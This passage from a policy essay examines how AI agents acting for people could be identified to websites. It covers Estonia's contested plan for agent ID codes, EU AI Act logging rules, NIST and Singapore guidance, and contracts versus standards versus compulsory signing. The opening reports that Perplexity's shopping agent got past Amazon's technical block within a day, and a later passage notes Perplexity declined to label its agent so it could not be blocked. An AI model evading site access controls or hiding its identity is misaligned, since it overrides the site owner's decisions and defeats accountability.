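Srinivasan wrote in January, and the August ruling exposed another limit. Amazon said it had a technical block in place and that Perplexity got past it within a day. Amazon still lost, because the court attributed the visit to the customer and did not consider whether Amazon had closed off access. An admission check can strengthen a site's case that a visit was unauthorised, but the site must first show that the defendant was the visitor.

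### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has come closest to a state scheme for identifying agents. Its residents already use a state-backed digital identity to sign documents and deal with government online, and some have begun using agents for such tasks. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* mentions an e-resident (a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity) who uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to deal with the tax authority and manage bank accounts. He steps in only occasionally to enter a security code.

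On 17 June 2026 the Estonian government announced that it would create digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes". Prime Minister Kristen Michal wanted it to be clear who was acting for whom, with what rights, and who was responsible. *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Estonian Government, 2026) gives examples of agents with limited rights, including one that may only view data, one that may prepare a document or draw up a payment, and one that may act only within a financial limit. The government also wanted the agents' actions to be verifiable and auditable.

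The name immediately drew objections, and one lawyer wrote that agents "need collars, not passports". Michal had called the code "an AI personal identification code" in a post that ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reproduced, and Estonians use personal identification codes for people.

By September officials had retreated. Anni Lehari runs Aruait, a project at the state's information system authority that prepares public services for agents. She told ERR News, in *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, that agents would not get personal codes and that the announcement had been a communications tactic. She didn't want to attach an unpredictable technology to something that public trust in the digital state depends on. A person whose agent applies for a building permit would remain responsible if something went wrong.

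The bill that followed was smaller than the original idea.

| | Earlier plan | Bill as the minister described it in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can register an agent | Individuals and companies | Individuals only |
| Agents per person | Several | One |
| What the code is | A digital identity for the agent | An extra code for the person, used when an agent acts for her |
| How the agent proves itself | Not settled | Still not settled |

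A central database would show which agent was acting for whom. Under this version, Ana would have one code for herself and another for her agent, so the tax authority could tell whether she or her software filed a return. But if she used one agent for taxes and another for travel, a single agent code couldn't distinguish them. Companies couldn't register agents at all, even though businesses probably file the most forms.

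The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the bill deficient and contradictory and warned that passing it would be dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR News that registration achieves nothing unless the agent has a strong way to authenticate itself or sign. Anyone who learns an agent's code can type it, whereas residents' ID cards are secure because each holds a secret key that works only with a PIN. Ansper wants agents to have equally strong protection, since people may give all their permissions to a weaker tool and make the whole system less secure.

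Only the Government Office approved the bill by the deadline; none of the ministries did. The Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate also criticized it. The industry association, ITL, said the bill should not go ahead in its current form, though its president, Ats Albre, thought the government was moving in the right direction. He wanted the law to make clear that the person remains responsible, for instance when an agent sends a company's figures to the statistics office.

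Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs, replied that registration would be voluntary and would impose no obligations on anyone, including service providers. She wanted to change the law first so that it wouldn't delay a technical solution later. If engineers found that giving agents their own means of authentication was impossible or too expensive, she said, nothing would happen.

Vahtras is right that an unused code does little harm, but her answer doesn't address Ansper's objection about what happens once people use it. A voluntary scheme with weak authentication would still endanger those who signed up. And if engineers find a strong solution, it may differ from the one described in the law.

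Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on AI agent codes on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a unique agent code. The parliament, the Riigikogu, still has to vote on it. Supporters call the plan bold and critics call it a publicity stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026).

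Aruait, which has a budget of one million euros and runs until April 2028, may matter more than the code. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* divides what an agent might do into retrieving information, taking action and obtaining a person's approval or signature, and permission for one does not cover the others. Public services would have to be able to check an agent's authority, stop accepting it once the person withdraws it, and establish afterwards what the agent did. The plan is to test this on one complete public service. That is much closer to what the June announcement promised, but Estonia has about 800 direct public services to bring under the same principles.

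### What binds today

Few existing rules deal with an agent that asks a website for access. Most protect people from deception or apply only to certain uses of AI.

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed duty to keep records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

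Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan usually qualifies, while an agent that buys Ana's train ticket normally would not. Article 12 also doesn't require most of the eight fields an investigator would want for her purchase. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and has no general requirement to record the principal or the limits of her permission.

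These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The US government's standards agency, NIST, is working on identity more directly. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying and authorising software and AI agents. The centre proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. It also invited comments, including on how to trace an agent's actions back to a person's authority. The paper creates no obligations.

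Singapore's guidance is also voluntary, but it goes further in substance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's media and technology regulator published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it, and that a person approve actions that are hard to undo. A Singaporean bank could follow all of this advice for its own agents and still have no way to recognise Ana's agent.

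Several other rules come close to the subject.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since August 2026 | AI systems that deal directly with people must let them know it, unless it is obvious |
| California's bot disclosure law | Binding since July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote |
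| US Better Online Ticket Sales Act | Binding since December 2016 | Nobody may get around technical controls that enforce limits on event tickets |
| China's labelling measures | Binding since September 2025 | Services must label AI-generated text, images, sound and video |
| Australia's *Guidance for AI Adoption* | Voluntary, from October 2025 | Organisations should name who is accountable and tell people when they use AI |

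None of these requires an agent to identify itself to a website. If Ana's agent chatted with a clerk at the railway, Article 50 could require its provider to make sure the clerk knew it was an AI. If the agent filled in the railway's form instead, there would be no person to inform.

The ticket law shows how a legislature can protect an admission check without requiring anyone's name. Congress aimed it at touts who use software to buy more seats than a seller allows. It prohibits getting around the seller's technical controls, so the seller doesn't have to establish who "accessed" a computer. It covers concerts, plays and sport at venues for more than 200 people, but not train tickets. If Ana's theatre tickets were on sale in the United States, it would cover them at most large theatres.

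### Leave it to contracts?

The simplest policy is to let sites and operators make their own agreements. Amazon's spokesperson Lara Hendrickson defended this approach when the company blocked Muse. According to Constantin, she pointed to food delivery apps, which work with the restaurants whose meals they sell. A restaurant may have good reasons not to join, and it knows them better than a regulator does. The parties can also change a contract within weeks when the technology changes, whereas Estonia had to start amending a law before anyone knew what the technology would be.

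But a delivery app builds its own business on the restaurant's menu, while Ana's agent places one order that she could have placed herself. Separate agreements also don't scale. If 200 operators each needed a contract with each of 10,000 sites, they would have to sign two million contracts. Large companies would sign with each other first, and a student with a home-made agent would get no reply. Contracts don't help the victim of a break-in, who never had an agreement with the operator.

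### Set standards and let people choose?

With a common standard, each operator and each site builds the system only once, so the same 200 operators and 10,000 sites would need 10,200 implementations. A government can encourage use of the standard without making it mandatory, by writing it into purchasing rules and accepting it in government services. If Estonia's tax authority accepted properly authenticated agents, companies would have a reason to build them, and banks might then accept the same credentials.

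A voluntary standard is weak because each side can wait for the other to adopt it first. Vahtras promised that nobody would have to register and no service would have to recognise the code, so Ana could register an agent and find that no website recognises it. Such a standard also does little about operators that prefer to stay unrecognised. Perplexity could have labelled its assistant in 2025 with one line in a header, but it declined. It had a sound commercial reason, because the label would have let Amazon block the assistant.

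### Make identity compulsory?

The best argument for making disclosure compulsory is that, while it is optional, an operator that names itself risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A law requiring every operator to sign its agents' requests would remove the advantage of hiding and give the victim of an intrusion a name to start from. Securities regulators already require this kind of traceability from brokers.

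Most of the burden of the law would fall on honest companies and hobbyists, because criminals and escaped agents would ignore it and it might be unenforceable against operators abroad. Srinivasan, who favours verifiable identity, warns that a new cartel could form if only agents approved by a handful of identity providers could use the web. She suggests simpler registration and exemptions for small developers, and wants competition authorities to watch how platforms use the checks.

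Compulsory signing would also make it much easier for sites to refuse agents, since each site could turn them all away with one rule. Ana would lose the choice that the Ninth Circuit thought worth protecting. A legislature could attach a condition, such as requiring a dominant shop that admits its own shopping agent to admit others that meet the same security rules. But the legislature would then be deciding whom a shop has to serve, and the shop would bear the cost of disputed orders.

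A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. It could apply to companies that run agents on their own servers, and only when an agent pays, logs in or changes an account. Reading a public page would stay anonymous, and the signature would name the operator rather than Ana. The duty would not cover agents that run on people's own devices, which the August ruling protects best.

Even this version needs a legal definition of an agent. Safari fills in an address when its user reaches the checkout, while Comet's assistant also finds the product and goes to the checkout itself. The definition would have to set the point between the two at which a browser feature becomes an agent that has to identify itself. Amazon and Perplexity have disagreed for more than a year about where one product falls, and a statute would have to settle the question for every browser, password manager and screen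 reader in use.
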